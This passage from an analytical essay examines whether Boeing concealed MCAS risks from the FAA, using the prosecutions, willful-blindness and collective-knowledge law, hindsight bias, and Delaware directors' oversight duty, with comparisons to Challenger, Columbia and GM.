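The plan is the best written evidence of intent in the case, but the employees intended to avoid attention, not to deny that MCAS existed. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly named MCAS to the FAA and called it new, and the committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system from regulators. MCAS was also technically part of Speed Trim. No senior official attended the meeting, and the committee did not show that anyone there thought MCAS was dangerous. The employees were therefore not suppressing a risk finding, though they were making it less likely that the FAA would examine MCAS closely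 enough to produce one.

According to a June 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which the committee quoted, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not review it in detail.

### Taking MCAS out of the manual

On March 30, 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed an FAA official to ask for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only far outside normal flight conditions. The official agreed. About three hours before Forkner's email, MAX program leaders had approved a more powerful MCAS that could also activate at low speeds, so his description was out of date.

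The committee could not establish that anyone had coordinated the two events, though the timing looks bad. It could not interview Forkner and found no evidence of whether he knew about the redesign. Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, said he had not known about Forkner's request. Teal answered "I don't recall" to four questions about it. Both Leverkuhn and Teal thought somebody should have told Forkner about the change.

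Forkner had earlier been more open about MCAS. In July 2014 he and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation with two slides explaining what the system did, but Southwest's pilots never got this information. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told the committee that the manuals were meant to help pilots fly the plane, not to "educate them on the system details". The committee thought the 2013 minutes contradicted this explanation. The minutes do show that some employees had other reasons, but the people who later edited the manual may have sincerely believed Muilenburg's explanation.

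Boeing's conduct after the first crash is harder to defend. On November 6, 2018, it sent pilots a bulletin about false sensor readings that did not mention MCAS. It described the system to airlines four days later, after some had asked for more information. In January 2019 Boeing still defended its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material. However, the FAA had also deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of its own emergency directive, so Boeing's omission is weak evidence that the company intended to deceive the regulator.

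The committee wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had been intentionally deceptive or had shown poor judgment. That seems right for March 2016. Forkner plainly meant to take MCAS out of the manual, but he was concealing a danger only if he knew that his description of MCAS was wrong.

### A stronger system that its chief engineer did not understand

The redesigned MCAS could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. Test pilots had found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, and engineers gave MCAS more authority to correct this. They did not redo their analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

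Leverkuhn and Teal, who led the program, both approved the redesign. But Teal told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS depended on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the program's engineers, who formally reported to other managers, though he said "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

In December 2015 one of those engineers, who was also an authorized representative, asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS kept countering the pilot's adjustments, the same engineer asked what would happen if the sensor's reading was false. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS "shuts down immediately". When another of the engineers asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue, a colleague didn't think so, but noted that a pilot could fight MCAS and eventually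 find the plane badly out of balance. Nine days after the test flight, engineers and pilots met and decided that they did not need to redesign the system to deal with false readings.

They made a disastrous mistake without hiding anything from one another. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1984, they examined a real warning and found reasons to discount it.

Knowledge of the redesign varied between FAA offices. The presentation at which Boeing's leaders approved it included a plan for FAA pilots to try the new version in a simulator and then in flight, which suggests that the redesign was not meant to be secret. Boeing said that FAA staff observed the new version in flight tests. But the official who let Forkner remove MCAS from the manual worked in a different office, which evaluated pilot training, and learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. A review by aviation authorities from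 several countries found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some of its safety documents to describe the change.

By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. So much of the work was inside the company, and the rest was so divided among FAA offices, that people could easily assume someone else had all the information. This is structural secrecy across two organizations. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed what Boeing had told it about MCAS and, in a draft report, found gaps but no violations of FAA rules.

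The redesign is therefore weak evidence that Boeing's leaders concealed anything. They approved a dangerous change and left it to others to inform the regulator. One of them approved it without knowing its basic features.

### The pilot who needed more than ten seconds

In autumn 2012, long before the redesign, Boeing tested in a simulator how pilots would react if the stabilizer moved unexpectedly during a steep turn. One test pilot, working closely with a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for failures likely to cause multiple deaths.

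The engineer who reported these results on November 1 asked his colleagues whether pilots with "training/knowledge" of MCAS would react fast enough for Boeing to rate the failure as hazardous, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and rate it as catastrophic. The rating mattered because FAA guidance said that no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, and MCAS relied on one sensor.

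Boeing kept the lower rating. It expected pilots to recognize a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they already trained for, and respond within four seconds. But a false sensor reading would also set off other alarms, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once. The engineer had also asked the question assuming that pilots would know about MCAS, but Boeing later removed it from their manual.

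Between 2015 and 2018 Boeing's engineers repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document on MCAS. At least four authorized representatives had prepared, reviewed, approved or received the document. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result, and Boeing said it had no obligation to share the document. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had not known about the result.

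The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure chose this as its example of concealment in its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The press release left out the full report's qualification that no rule required Boeing to give the FAA this information.

Several people at Boeing clearly knew about the test, and at least one understood why it mattered, but there is no evidence that they wanted to keep it from the FAA. Boeing copied the result into six successive documents, which people trying to hide it would not usually do. Those who knew may have considered four seconds normal and the slower pilot an exception.

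The authorized representatives are harder to excuse than ordinary employees because they were supposed to act for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such fears may have led to organizational silence, but the survey doesn't connect them to this test, so the available evidence points to an escalation failure.

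### A warning that worked on one plane in five

As a standard feature, the MAX was supposed to warn its pilots if the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A dial displaying the angle of attack was an optional extra, and fewer than 20 percent of the planes delivered before the Lion Air crash had one.

The alert stopped working on the other planes by accident. In 2014 Boeing told its software supplier, Rockwell Collins, to make the alert depend on the dial, then reversed that instruction, and Collins delivered software in which the alert worked without the dial. In May 2015 Boeing reported a different fault: the alert could appear when there was no valid sensor reading to compare. Collins fixed this by making the software check for the dial before displaying the alert. Boeing tested the fix in July and accepted it without noticing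 that it disabled the alert on every plane that lacked the dial.

In August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX, Boeing discovered the mistake. Engineers, pilots and an authorized representative reviewed it and decided the missing alert did not make the plane less safe. They postponed the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to introduce a new version of the MAX. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it, and Collins wrongly believed that the airlines knew. In August 2018 Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time a Lion Air MAX crashed ten weeks later, Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 planes without a working alert.

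On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, the same bad sensor had triggered MCAS, but the crew regained control and landed safely. A working alert could have led them or the mechanics to the sensor before the plane took off again.

This episode comes closest of the four to deliberate concealment. Boeing's staff knew that the alert did not work, and the draft notice shows that somebody thought the airlines should be told. Boeing kept delivering planes and manuals that gave customers the wrong impression. But the committee could not explain why nobody sent the notice, so it is unclear whether someone decided to hold it back. The staff also seem to have believed that the fault was unimportant, and neither Boeing nor the FAA classed the alert as critical to safety. However, the FAA's acting administrator told the committee that every MAX had to have a working alert because it was part of the approved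 design.

Boeing said its senior leaders learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash. The committee identified only engineers, pilots and other specialists as having known earlier. Their silence misled the airlines, intentionally or not, but there is no good evidence of a cover-up in the narrow sense.

### A culture of concealment or two pilots

Boeing's agreement with federal prosecutors in January 2021 covered only a small part of this history. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility. The two employees were technical pilots who had dealt with the FAA office that evaluated training. The agreement stated that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct,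 and that other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about MCAS's wider range.

The case against the pilots was strongest for the months after the redesign. In November 2016 Forkner messaged a colleague that MCAS was active at low speed in a simulator, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The word "unknowingly" is evidence that he did not deliberately mislead them in March 2016. But in January 2017 he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another document, the tables listing differences between the MAX and the previous 737. If he understood by then that MCAS could activate at low speed, and withheld this so that the FAA would not require more training, he deliberately suppressed it. His lawyers said the November message was about a simulator that wasn't working properly.

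The charge did not cover the unsent notice or the ten-second test. The committee may still have been right about them, because prosecutors needed a crime they could prove and an account Boeing would sign, while the committee could also criticize lawful conduct. Boeing's admissions deserve weight for the same reason as GM's, but the statement clearing senior managers deserves less because it served Boeing's interest.

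These episodes involved different people with different reasons, so they are also a limited basis for a claim about Boeing's "culture". The employees all disclosed what they thought the rules required and seldom asked what a pilot or regulator would want to know. Boeing had also made simulator training so expensive for itself that its staff had a strong reason to welcome an argument against it. In December 2017 Forkner boasted to a colleague that his efforts to talk airlines out of simulators saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money. All this is good evidence of a culture of minimal disclosure, but weaker evidence that people throughout the company were hiding things they knew to be dangerous.

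Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, agreed that certification needed changes but wanted Congress to base them on expert recommendations, not a partisan investigation. His objection is a reason to be careful with the majority's wording, but it gives little reason to doubt the emails. The inspector general independently reached a similar conclusion about how Boeing had presented MCAS. The inspector general also put much of the responsibility on the government, and in a second report in February 2021 criticized weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation processes.

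### What the acquittal shows

Forkner is the only person prosecutors have tried over the MAX. In March 2022 a federal jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of wire fraud. Prosecutors had accused him of deceiving the FAA as part of a scheme to defraud airlines that bought the plane. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expansion of MCAS and that he was a scapegoat.

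The verdict means that the jurors were not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt of everything the prosecutors had to prove. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell from the verdict whether they doubted that Forkner knew about the change, that he meant to deceive anyone, or that he was trying to get money from the airlines. The verdict is not a finding that Boeing told the FAA everything it should have, and it does not apply to people who were not on trial.

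Even so, Forkner's acquittal weakens the account in Boeing's agreement, in which the company admitted that he and another employee had acted with intent. A company can agree to a description of its employees' intentions because a settlement is cheaper or safer than a trial, and the employees do not approve the wording. The claim that Forkner deliberately misled the FAA is therefore unproven, and treating Boeing's admission as proof would be unfair to him.

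### How the case against Boeing ended

The prosecution of Boeing lasted much longer than Forkner's and never reached a jury. *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a Department of Justice history of the case, is the source for most of the steps below.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charge Boeing and agree to defer the prosecution |
| October 2022 | The court rules that the conspiracy Boeing admitted to directly harmed relatives of the dead, making them crime victims |
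| January 2023 | Boeing pleads not guilty at its arraignment |
| May 2024 | Prosecutors declare that Boeing has broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program against fraud |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | The court rejects the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors and Boeing sign a non-prosecution agreement |
| November 2025 | The court dismisses the charge |
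| March 2026 | The Fifth Circuit rejects the families' challenge |

Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge because he believed he had no authority to refuse, so the dismissal was not a judgment that the allegations were false. According to Insurance Journal, he said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

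The families asked the appeals court to set aside both agreements. The Fifth Circuit ruled that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already released prosecutors from it. It also found that prosecutors had adequately consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that it lacked jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public interest. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that the same court had called their challenge to the first agreement premature in 2023 and now called it too late. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

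Shareholders separately sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety. Prosecutors can bring the criminal charge again if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

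## Deliberate ignorance and how inquiries choose between explanations

A manager who suspects a danger can avoid both reporting it and lying about it by never finding out for certain. Such a manager has no finding to hide, but isn't innocently ignorant either. In all four historical cases, important people did not know important facts, and investigators had to decide what kind of ignorance it was.

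Judges have dealt with deliberate ignorance for well over a century, mostly in cases unrelated to safety. In 1882 an American judge told a jury that nobody may "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance.

### When avoiding a fact counts as knowing it

The leading American test for deliberate ignorance comes from a U.S. Supreme Court case about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had an American patent on its fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to supply a similar one to Sunbeam in the United States. It bought an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, which therefore had no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for American patents but did not tell him that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a favorable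 opinion.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent, which the Court held to require knowledge of the infringement. Nobody had direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. By eight votes to one, the justices ruled that willful blindness was enough. It has two requirements:

1. The person actually believes that a fact is very probably true.
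2. The person takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

This is stricter than recklessness, which requires knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which requires only that someone should have known of the risk. The appeals court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without doing anything.

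Pentalpha's president knew that products for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings. But the most telling evidence was that the company did not tell its own lawyer about the fryer's origin. The justices could think of no reason for withholding this except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, because someone can think a fact very likely and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that avoiding knowledge is always as bad as having it, and suggested that a person's reasons for staying ignorant may matter. Kennedy would have treated the avoidance as possible evidence that Pentalpha did know. This would suit many accident inquiries, since people who carefully avoid a subject often know a good deal about it. But it would not cover someone who suspected the truth and succeeded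 in not finding out.

### An executive who bans written warnings

Suppose an executive at the boiler company hears that several customers' safety valves have stuck in cold weather, and tells the engineers to put nothing about the valves in writing. That instruction alone does not meet either requirement for willful blindness. The executive may not believe the valves are probably defective, and a ban on memos does not keep the executive ignorant if the engineers can still explain the problem in person.

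The right description depends on what the executive believes and what else the executive does:

| What the executive believes | What the executive does | Description |
|---|---|---|
| The valves probably stick | Bans memos, refuses to discuss the valves and cancels the cold tests | Willful blindness |
| The valves definitely stick | Bans memos so that the regulator will find none | Deliberate suppression |
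| There is a serious risk that they stick | Keeps selling boilers and never asks for a test | Recklessness |
| The valves are fine, though a careful executive would have seen the risk | Repeats a lawyer's standard advice about e-mail | Negligence |
| The valves are fine, after a proper test | Asks for urgent concerns by telephone and has someone log the calls | No fault |

An investigator would therefore need evidence of what the executive believed, as well as the ban. Complaints the executive had read would help, and so would a sign of private caution, such as the executive having moved their own boiler out of an unheated garage.

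The engineers can't tell which row of the table applies. They learn only that warnings about the valve are unwelcome, and some will stop giving them. A ban can therefore create organizational silence even if the executive had an innocent reason for it.

### Ignorance as an asset

The sociologist Linsey McGoey describes a wider practice she calls strategic ignorance. In an interview with New Humanist, she defined it as the ability to "exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. People can do this without meeting the legal test. A company that doesn't think a side effect is likely to be serious might leave it unstudied, and later benefit from having no data.

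McGoey (2012), in *The logic of strategic ignorance*, argues that ignorance helps institutions command resources and deny liability after a crisis. She studied the American licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over "who can attest to the least knowledge" of a drug's safety and effectiveness.

Another of McGoey's examples appears in the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019). She said officials in Qatar were refusing to properly investigate migrant workers' deaths on stadium building sites, and found it easier to record them as accidents. Without an investigation, there is no finding to suppress or fail to pass on.

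Arranged ignorance and honest ignorance look alike afterwards. New Humanist introduces McGoey's argument with Rupert Murdoch, who said during Britain's phone-hacking scandal that he had known nothing of the crimes in his media business. That defense alone doesn't show whether a chief executive avoided the facts or never received them. McGoey believes that strategic ignorance works because it is hard to detect and prosecute. She may well be right, but this also makes her account hard to test. Her idea is more useful for deciding where to look, such as at tests that nobody ordered, than for reaching a verdict on a particular person.

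Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, applies a similar term to organizations that fail to act on readily available knowledge. This broad usage would cover NASA, GM and Boeing, including many employees who had done nothing to keep themselves uninformed.

### Adding up what employees know

At GM, some engineers knew the ignition key could slip, and others knew the airbags needed power. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can treat a company as knowing everything its employees separately know. The case usually cited for this doctrine is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987).

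Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer of one bank handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. At the bank's trial, the judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let the jury convict it just for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge and should not escape liability by showing that no one person had all of it.

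The jury also had to find that the bank had broken the law willfully, either because an employee had deliberately failed to file a report or because the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. A teller testified that a head teller had once chosen not to report the withdrawals because the man was "a good customer". Other employees suspected that he was a bookie and was using several checks to avoid the reports. Yet the customer and both head tellers were acquitted, and only the bank was convicted.

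The judge had good reason to keep willfulness separate from knowledge. Suppose one engineer knows that hitting a pothole can turn the key, and another knows that turning the key disables the airbags. Together these facts imply that a pothole can disable the airbags. Their company could have known this, and perhaps should have. But neither engineer believes it, so neither can be trying to hide it. Three hundred more engineers would make no difference unless one of them put the two facts together. If anything, widely scattered knowledge is evidence against concealment, because it makes it less likely that anyone understood the danger. The exception is when a manager keeps the two groups of engineers apart to stop them from sharing what they know.

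Later courts have resisted using the doctrine to prove fraud. The D.C. Circuit (2010) considered a case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material. SAIC had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, although it also worked with companies that had a stake in the recycling. The trial judge told jurors to combine all the employees' knowledge in "one collective pool of information", and they found that SAIC had knowingly made false claims. The verdict would have cost the company about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties.

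The D.C. Circuit set aside the fraud judgment. It quoted another court's complaint that the doctrine lets plaintiffs piece together "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from officials who may never have been in contact. A company could then be liable for fraud because of a communication failure. The judges distinguished *Bank of New England* by saying that proof of intent there had depended on specific employees. That reading is generous, because the jurors in that case could also have convicted the bank for organizational indifference without agreeing on a guilty employee.

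However, the D.C. Circuit did not excuse companies that arrange to stay ignorant. In 1986 Congress had extended the law on false claims to cover "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth. A Senate report criticized "ostrich-like" conduct by officers who insulated themselves from what their subordinates were doing. The court said a plaintiff could therefore use a company's structure as evidence that its ignorance was deliberate or reckless. Accident investigators can also use a company's structure as evidence, by asking who divided up the information and why. This usually reveals more than listing everything the employees jointly knew.

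### Five signs and their innocent readings

Investigators can't observe intent, so they infer it from what people wrote and did. A sign of suppression is useful only if it is more common when people are hiding something than when they are not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts with a 20 percent estimate of the chance of suppression. Evidence that turns up in 80 percent of suppressions and 60 percent of honest failures raises the estimate only to 25 percent. Evidence that turns up in 40 percent of suppressions but just 2 percent of honest failures raises it to 83 percent. A lot of suspicious-looking material can therefore prove very little if honest failures often produce it too.

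Dated documents are the best evidence of what people could have known at the time, but people don't always read what they receive. GM's legal department had the Wisconsin police report for seven years, and hardly anyone opened it. A reply that discusses the danger is much stronger evidence than a name on a distribution list. Dates can also show how people behaved after an unmistakable warning. On August 7, 1984, law enforcement officers told Bank of New England employees that the customer's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had about a week to report a July 31 withdrawal on time, but didn't. The First Circuit allowed jurors to treat this as evidence of the bank's earlier attitude. The failure to report is not conclusive, because people who learn of an investigation may do nothing until a lawyer advises them.

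Describing the same thing differently to different audiences is suspicious. Boeing's employees did this with MCAS and, unusually, wrote down why. Without a stated reason, the difference may only reflect what each audience needs. NASA's senior officials got one chart instead of 18 pages because they had a whole shuttle to review. An investigator can ask whether someone with no stake in the decision would have cut the same material. In Pentalpha's case, such a person would not have, because the lawyer needed to know about SEB's fryer to do the job properly.

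Instructions not to record concerns also have an ordinary explanation. Lawyers warn employees against speculating in e-mails because a careless guess can look like an established fact in court. Such a rule should apply to good news as well as bad, and should leave staff another way to record the facts. Deleting an accurate word because a regulator might notice it, as GM's investigators did with "stall", is harder to defend.

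A manager who punishes an employee for a warning can hardly claim never to have heard it. But the manager may have sincerely thought the warning was wrong, or may have demoted the employee for some other reason. Inquiries can help test the second possibility by checking whether colleagues with similar records who kept quiet were treated better.

Financial gain is usually the weakest evidence of deliberate suppression, because almost any decision to keep flying or selling saves somebody money. People who stand to gain may also deceive themselves as well as others, as Boeing's employees perhaps did about simulator training. Behavior that makes no sense without a guilty purpose is stronger evidence. Pentalpha, for example, paid for a legal opinion but withheld the fact its lawyer needed to make the opinion useful.

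Investigators should also avoid counting the same cause several times. For instance, a lawsuit might lead within a month to cautious memos, guarded public statements and an argument with an outspoken engineer.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

Everyone who studies an accident knows that it happened, and this makes the earlier warnings seem clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect, now called hindsight bias, in experiments published in 1975. In one, he gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 percent, compared with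 21 percent among those who did not know the result.

In further experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or to estimate how others who did not know it would answer. Knowing the outcome still affected their answers, so trying to ignore it is not a reliable remedy.

This matters for willful blindness because the test depends on how probable the danger seemed at the time. If an investigator overestimates that probability, an honest misjudgment can look like an effort to avoid the truth. Hindsight affects witnesses too. Vaughan notes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that NASA's decision makers considered their actions normal before the Challenger disaster but saw them as deviant afterward, so their later regret is poor evidence of what they had believed.

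An inquiry can check for hindsight bias by looking for similar warnings that came to nothing. If the boiler company's files contain four hundred memos as alarming as the one about the valve, and almost all of them concern parts that never failed, a manager had less reason to single that one out. But some warnings are alarming even without hindsight. In a memo written six months before the Challenger accident, Boisjoly predicted a possible loss of life.

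### What each inquiry had to decide

The purpose of an inquiry affects which explanation it favors. An accident board that wants to prevent another loss looks for causes the organization can change. Prosecutors have to prove that a particular defendant broke a particular law, which draws them toward a few people with incriminating messages. A legislative committee may want to build support for a new law, and a company's lawyers have to protect the company.

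Reports that investigators "found no cover-up" can mean different things, depending on the investigators' purpose and the standard of proof. The Columbia board was not looking for culprits. Valukas was, but on GM's behalf. A criminal jury like Mark Forkner's must acquit a defendant it thinks is only probably guilty, but in a civil fraud case like SAIC's, the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

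Appeals courts usually decide whether a jury could have reached its verdict, not whether they would have reached the same one. In *Global-Tech*, the U.S. Supreme Court viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to SEB and held that a jury could easily have found Pentalpha willfully blind. The jurors had not considered that question under the two-part test, because the Court announced the test only after the trial.

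### Whether punishment would help

Prosecutors and legislators often assume that managers are what Vaughan calls "amoral calculators", who break rules when they expect to gain more than they would lose in penalties. If that assumption is right, heavier penalties should prevent misconduct. Vaughan argues that heavier penalties fail when deviance has become normal, because people who think they are following the rules do not weigh the punishment for breaking them, however severe. NASA's managers expected the launch to bring benefits, not losses.

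Vaughan cites some evidence that people weigh the costs and benefits of misconduct less often than is commonly supposed. A review of 17 cases of misconduct by public agencies found that kind of careful weighing in only two. Another study followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found that prison had not made them less likely to offend again. Surveys that asked managers about hypothetical crimes did find some deterrent effect in some situations, but Vaughan criticizes them because they told people that the conduct was illegal and spelled out the consequences, which rarely happens at work.

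The Ford Pinto case shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of decision apart. A Ford memo compared the cost of fixing a dangerous design with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 a life. The decision was clearly calculated, but Francis Cullen, who wrote the main study of the case, told Vaughan that Ford's staff may have regarded the comparison as "simply good business". If so, they made the calculation without thinking they were doing anything wrong.

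Vaughan calls punishment "appropriate" when people cause social harm, but argues that it isn't enough. If a company dismisses a manager but keeps the same deadlines and budget, the next manager will face the same pressures. Fines can make those pressures worse by leaving the company with less money. She suggests frequent visits by regulators who do not share the organization's habits, better internal reporting systems, and requirements that leaders match their goals to their resources.

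The objection to leniency is that if executives face serious consequences only for dangers they knew about, they have a reason to discourage memos, postpone tests and let subordinates handle bad news. Unlike the engineers on the Challenger teleconference, the people who design a company's reporting system have time and legal advice, and they are much more likely to think about future liability. Punishing them for deliberately avoiding information could therefore work even if punishing the engineers for a sincere mistake would not.

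Vaughan's argument is stronger for people whose standards have slipped without their noticing than for people who arrange not to know. She accepts that some organizations produce amoral calculation, so she and her critics mainly disagree about how common it is. A sensible policy would treat honest errors leniently when people report them, and punish steps taken to keep a probable danger out of sight. But investigators would have to distinguish the two reliably, and a rule that punished every gap in an executive's knowledge could lead subordinates to send everything upward to protect themselves. As Vaughan observes of NASA, people with too much paper on their desks leave a lot of it unread.

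### The four historical cases compared

The table gives the best-supported answers to the five questions for each case. Boeing's column covers several findings, which different people held at different times.

| Question | Challenger | Columbia | General Motors | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the finding? | Engineers and managers at Thiokol and Marshall | Hundreds of people knew of the strike, but mainly the debris team knew how uncertain its analysis was | Different employees held separate pieces until about 2012, when some investigators, supervisors and lawyers had the whole | Engineers, test pilots and some of the FAA's authorized representatives |
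| Did they see it as a danger? | Several engineers did, but most managers thought the risk acceptable | Some engineers did, but managers expected only a repair job | Most saw an inconvenience at first, but some understood the danger by 2012 | At least one engineer saw why the slow pilot response mattered, but others discounted the risk |
| Did it reach someone with authority? | Headquarters knew of the erosion, but the top launch officials never heard the final objections | The strike did, but the engineers' strongest doubts did not | The stalling reached committees that could have fixed it, but Barra learned of the defect only in 2014 | Program leaders approved the stronger MCAS but said they did not know of the slow pilot response |
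| Did anyone direct or choose its withholding? | Two managers chose not to tell Aldrich, probably because they thought the matter settled | There is no good evidence of this, though Ham cancelled the request for pictures without consulting the debris team | Yes, from the spring of 2012, by GM's own admission, but there is no evidence that senior executives directed it | Employees chose wording to limit scrutiny, but the claim that Forkner deliberately misled the FAA remains unproven |
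| Who ended up misled? | The top launch officials | Mission managers and the crew | The regulator, customers and GM's own investigators | FAA training officials, airlines and pilots |

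## What directors must be told

General Motors' directors learned about the defective ignition switch in February 2014, the month the recall began, although some of the company's investigators and lawyers had understood the defect for nearly two years. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to find out but lost. In 2021, a different judge on the same court let a similar suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX go ahead.

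GM and Boeing, like many large American companies, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide how hard their directors must try to stay informed. Directors of AI developers organized in Delaware have the same duty. California has added a reporting law for the largest AI developers, and OpenAI has made further promises to two state attorneys general.

### Why a board may not know

Most directors of a large company work for it only part-time. Managers run the business between board meetings, write most of the papers the directors read and decide what to leave out. They have to leave out a great deal because the directors don't have time to read everything.

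Suppose the boiler company's directors never hear about the valve that took nine seconds to close. The head of engineering may have lied to them about the tests, or may have discussed a late delivery instead, believing that no customer's valve would ever get that cold. Or the directors may have spent every meeting on sales and never asked for a safety report. The minutes would not mention a slow valve in any of these cases.

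A manager who lies to the directors about a risk finding is deliberately suppressing it, whereas a sincere misjudgment is an escalation failure. The directors are among the victims of a lie unless they had reason to be suspicious. Directors who never asked about a risk are to blame for not hearing of it, because people soon learn which subjects a board isn't interested in, although their managers may share the fault. An investigator therefore needs to know what the manager understood and whether any rule required the manager to report it.

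### Delaware's oversight duty

Delaware law requires directors to try in good faith to have a reporting system for the company's central risks and to respond to its warnings. This oversight duty comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders wanted the directors to cover the loss. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board can't simply wait for bad news to arrive. He also made the duty hard to breach, since directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight."

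Later courts described two ways directors can breach their duty of oversight, and the Delaware Court of Chancery restated them in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). Directors may have "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system", or they may have set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, it is a breach only if they knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough. This resembles willful blindness, except that directors can breach the duty without suspecting any particular danger.

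Shareholders rarely won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries. Three people had died in a listeria outbreak linked to its ice cream. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had seen test results showing contamination, but nothing in the minutes suggested they had told the directors. The company answered that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court did not think this was enough, because food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream and the board itself has to monitor it.

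After *Marchand*, "nobody told us" is a weak defense for directors who made no arrangement to be told. The case did not settle what managers owed the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery did that in January 2023 with *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), which the law firm Goodwin (2023) described as the first Delaware decision to expressly apply the oversight duty to officers as well as directors.

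McDonald's shareholders sued its former head of human resources, alleging that he let a culture of sexual harassment develop, harassed employees himself and did not report the problem to the directors, even after workers in 30 cities walked out. The judge refused to dismiss the suit. Under the ruling, officers have to watch for warning signs in their own area and deal with them or report them upward. An officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because another department is responsible.

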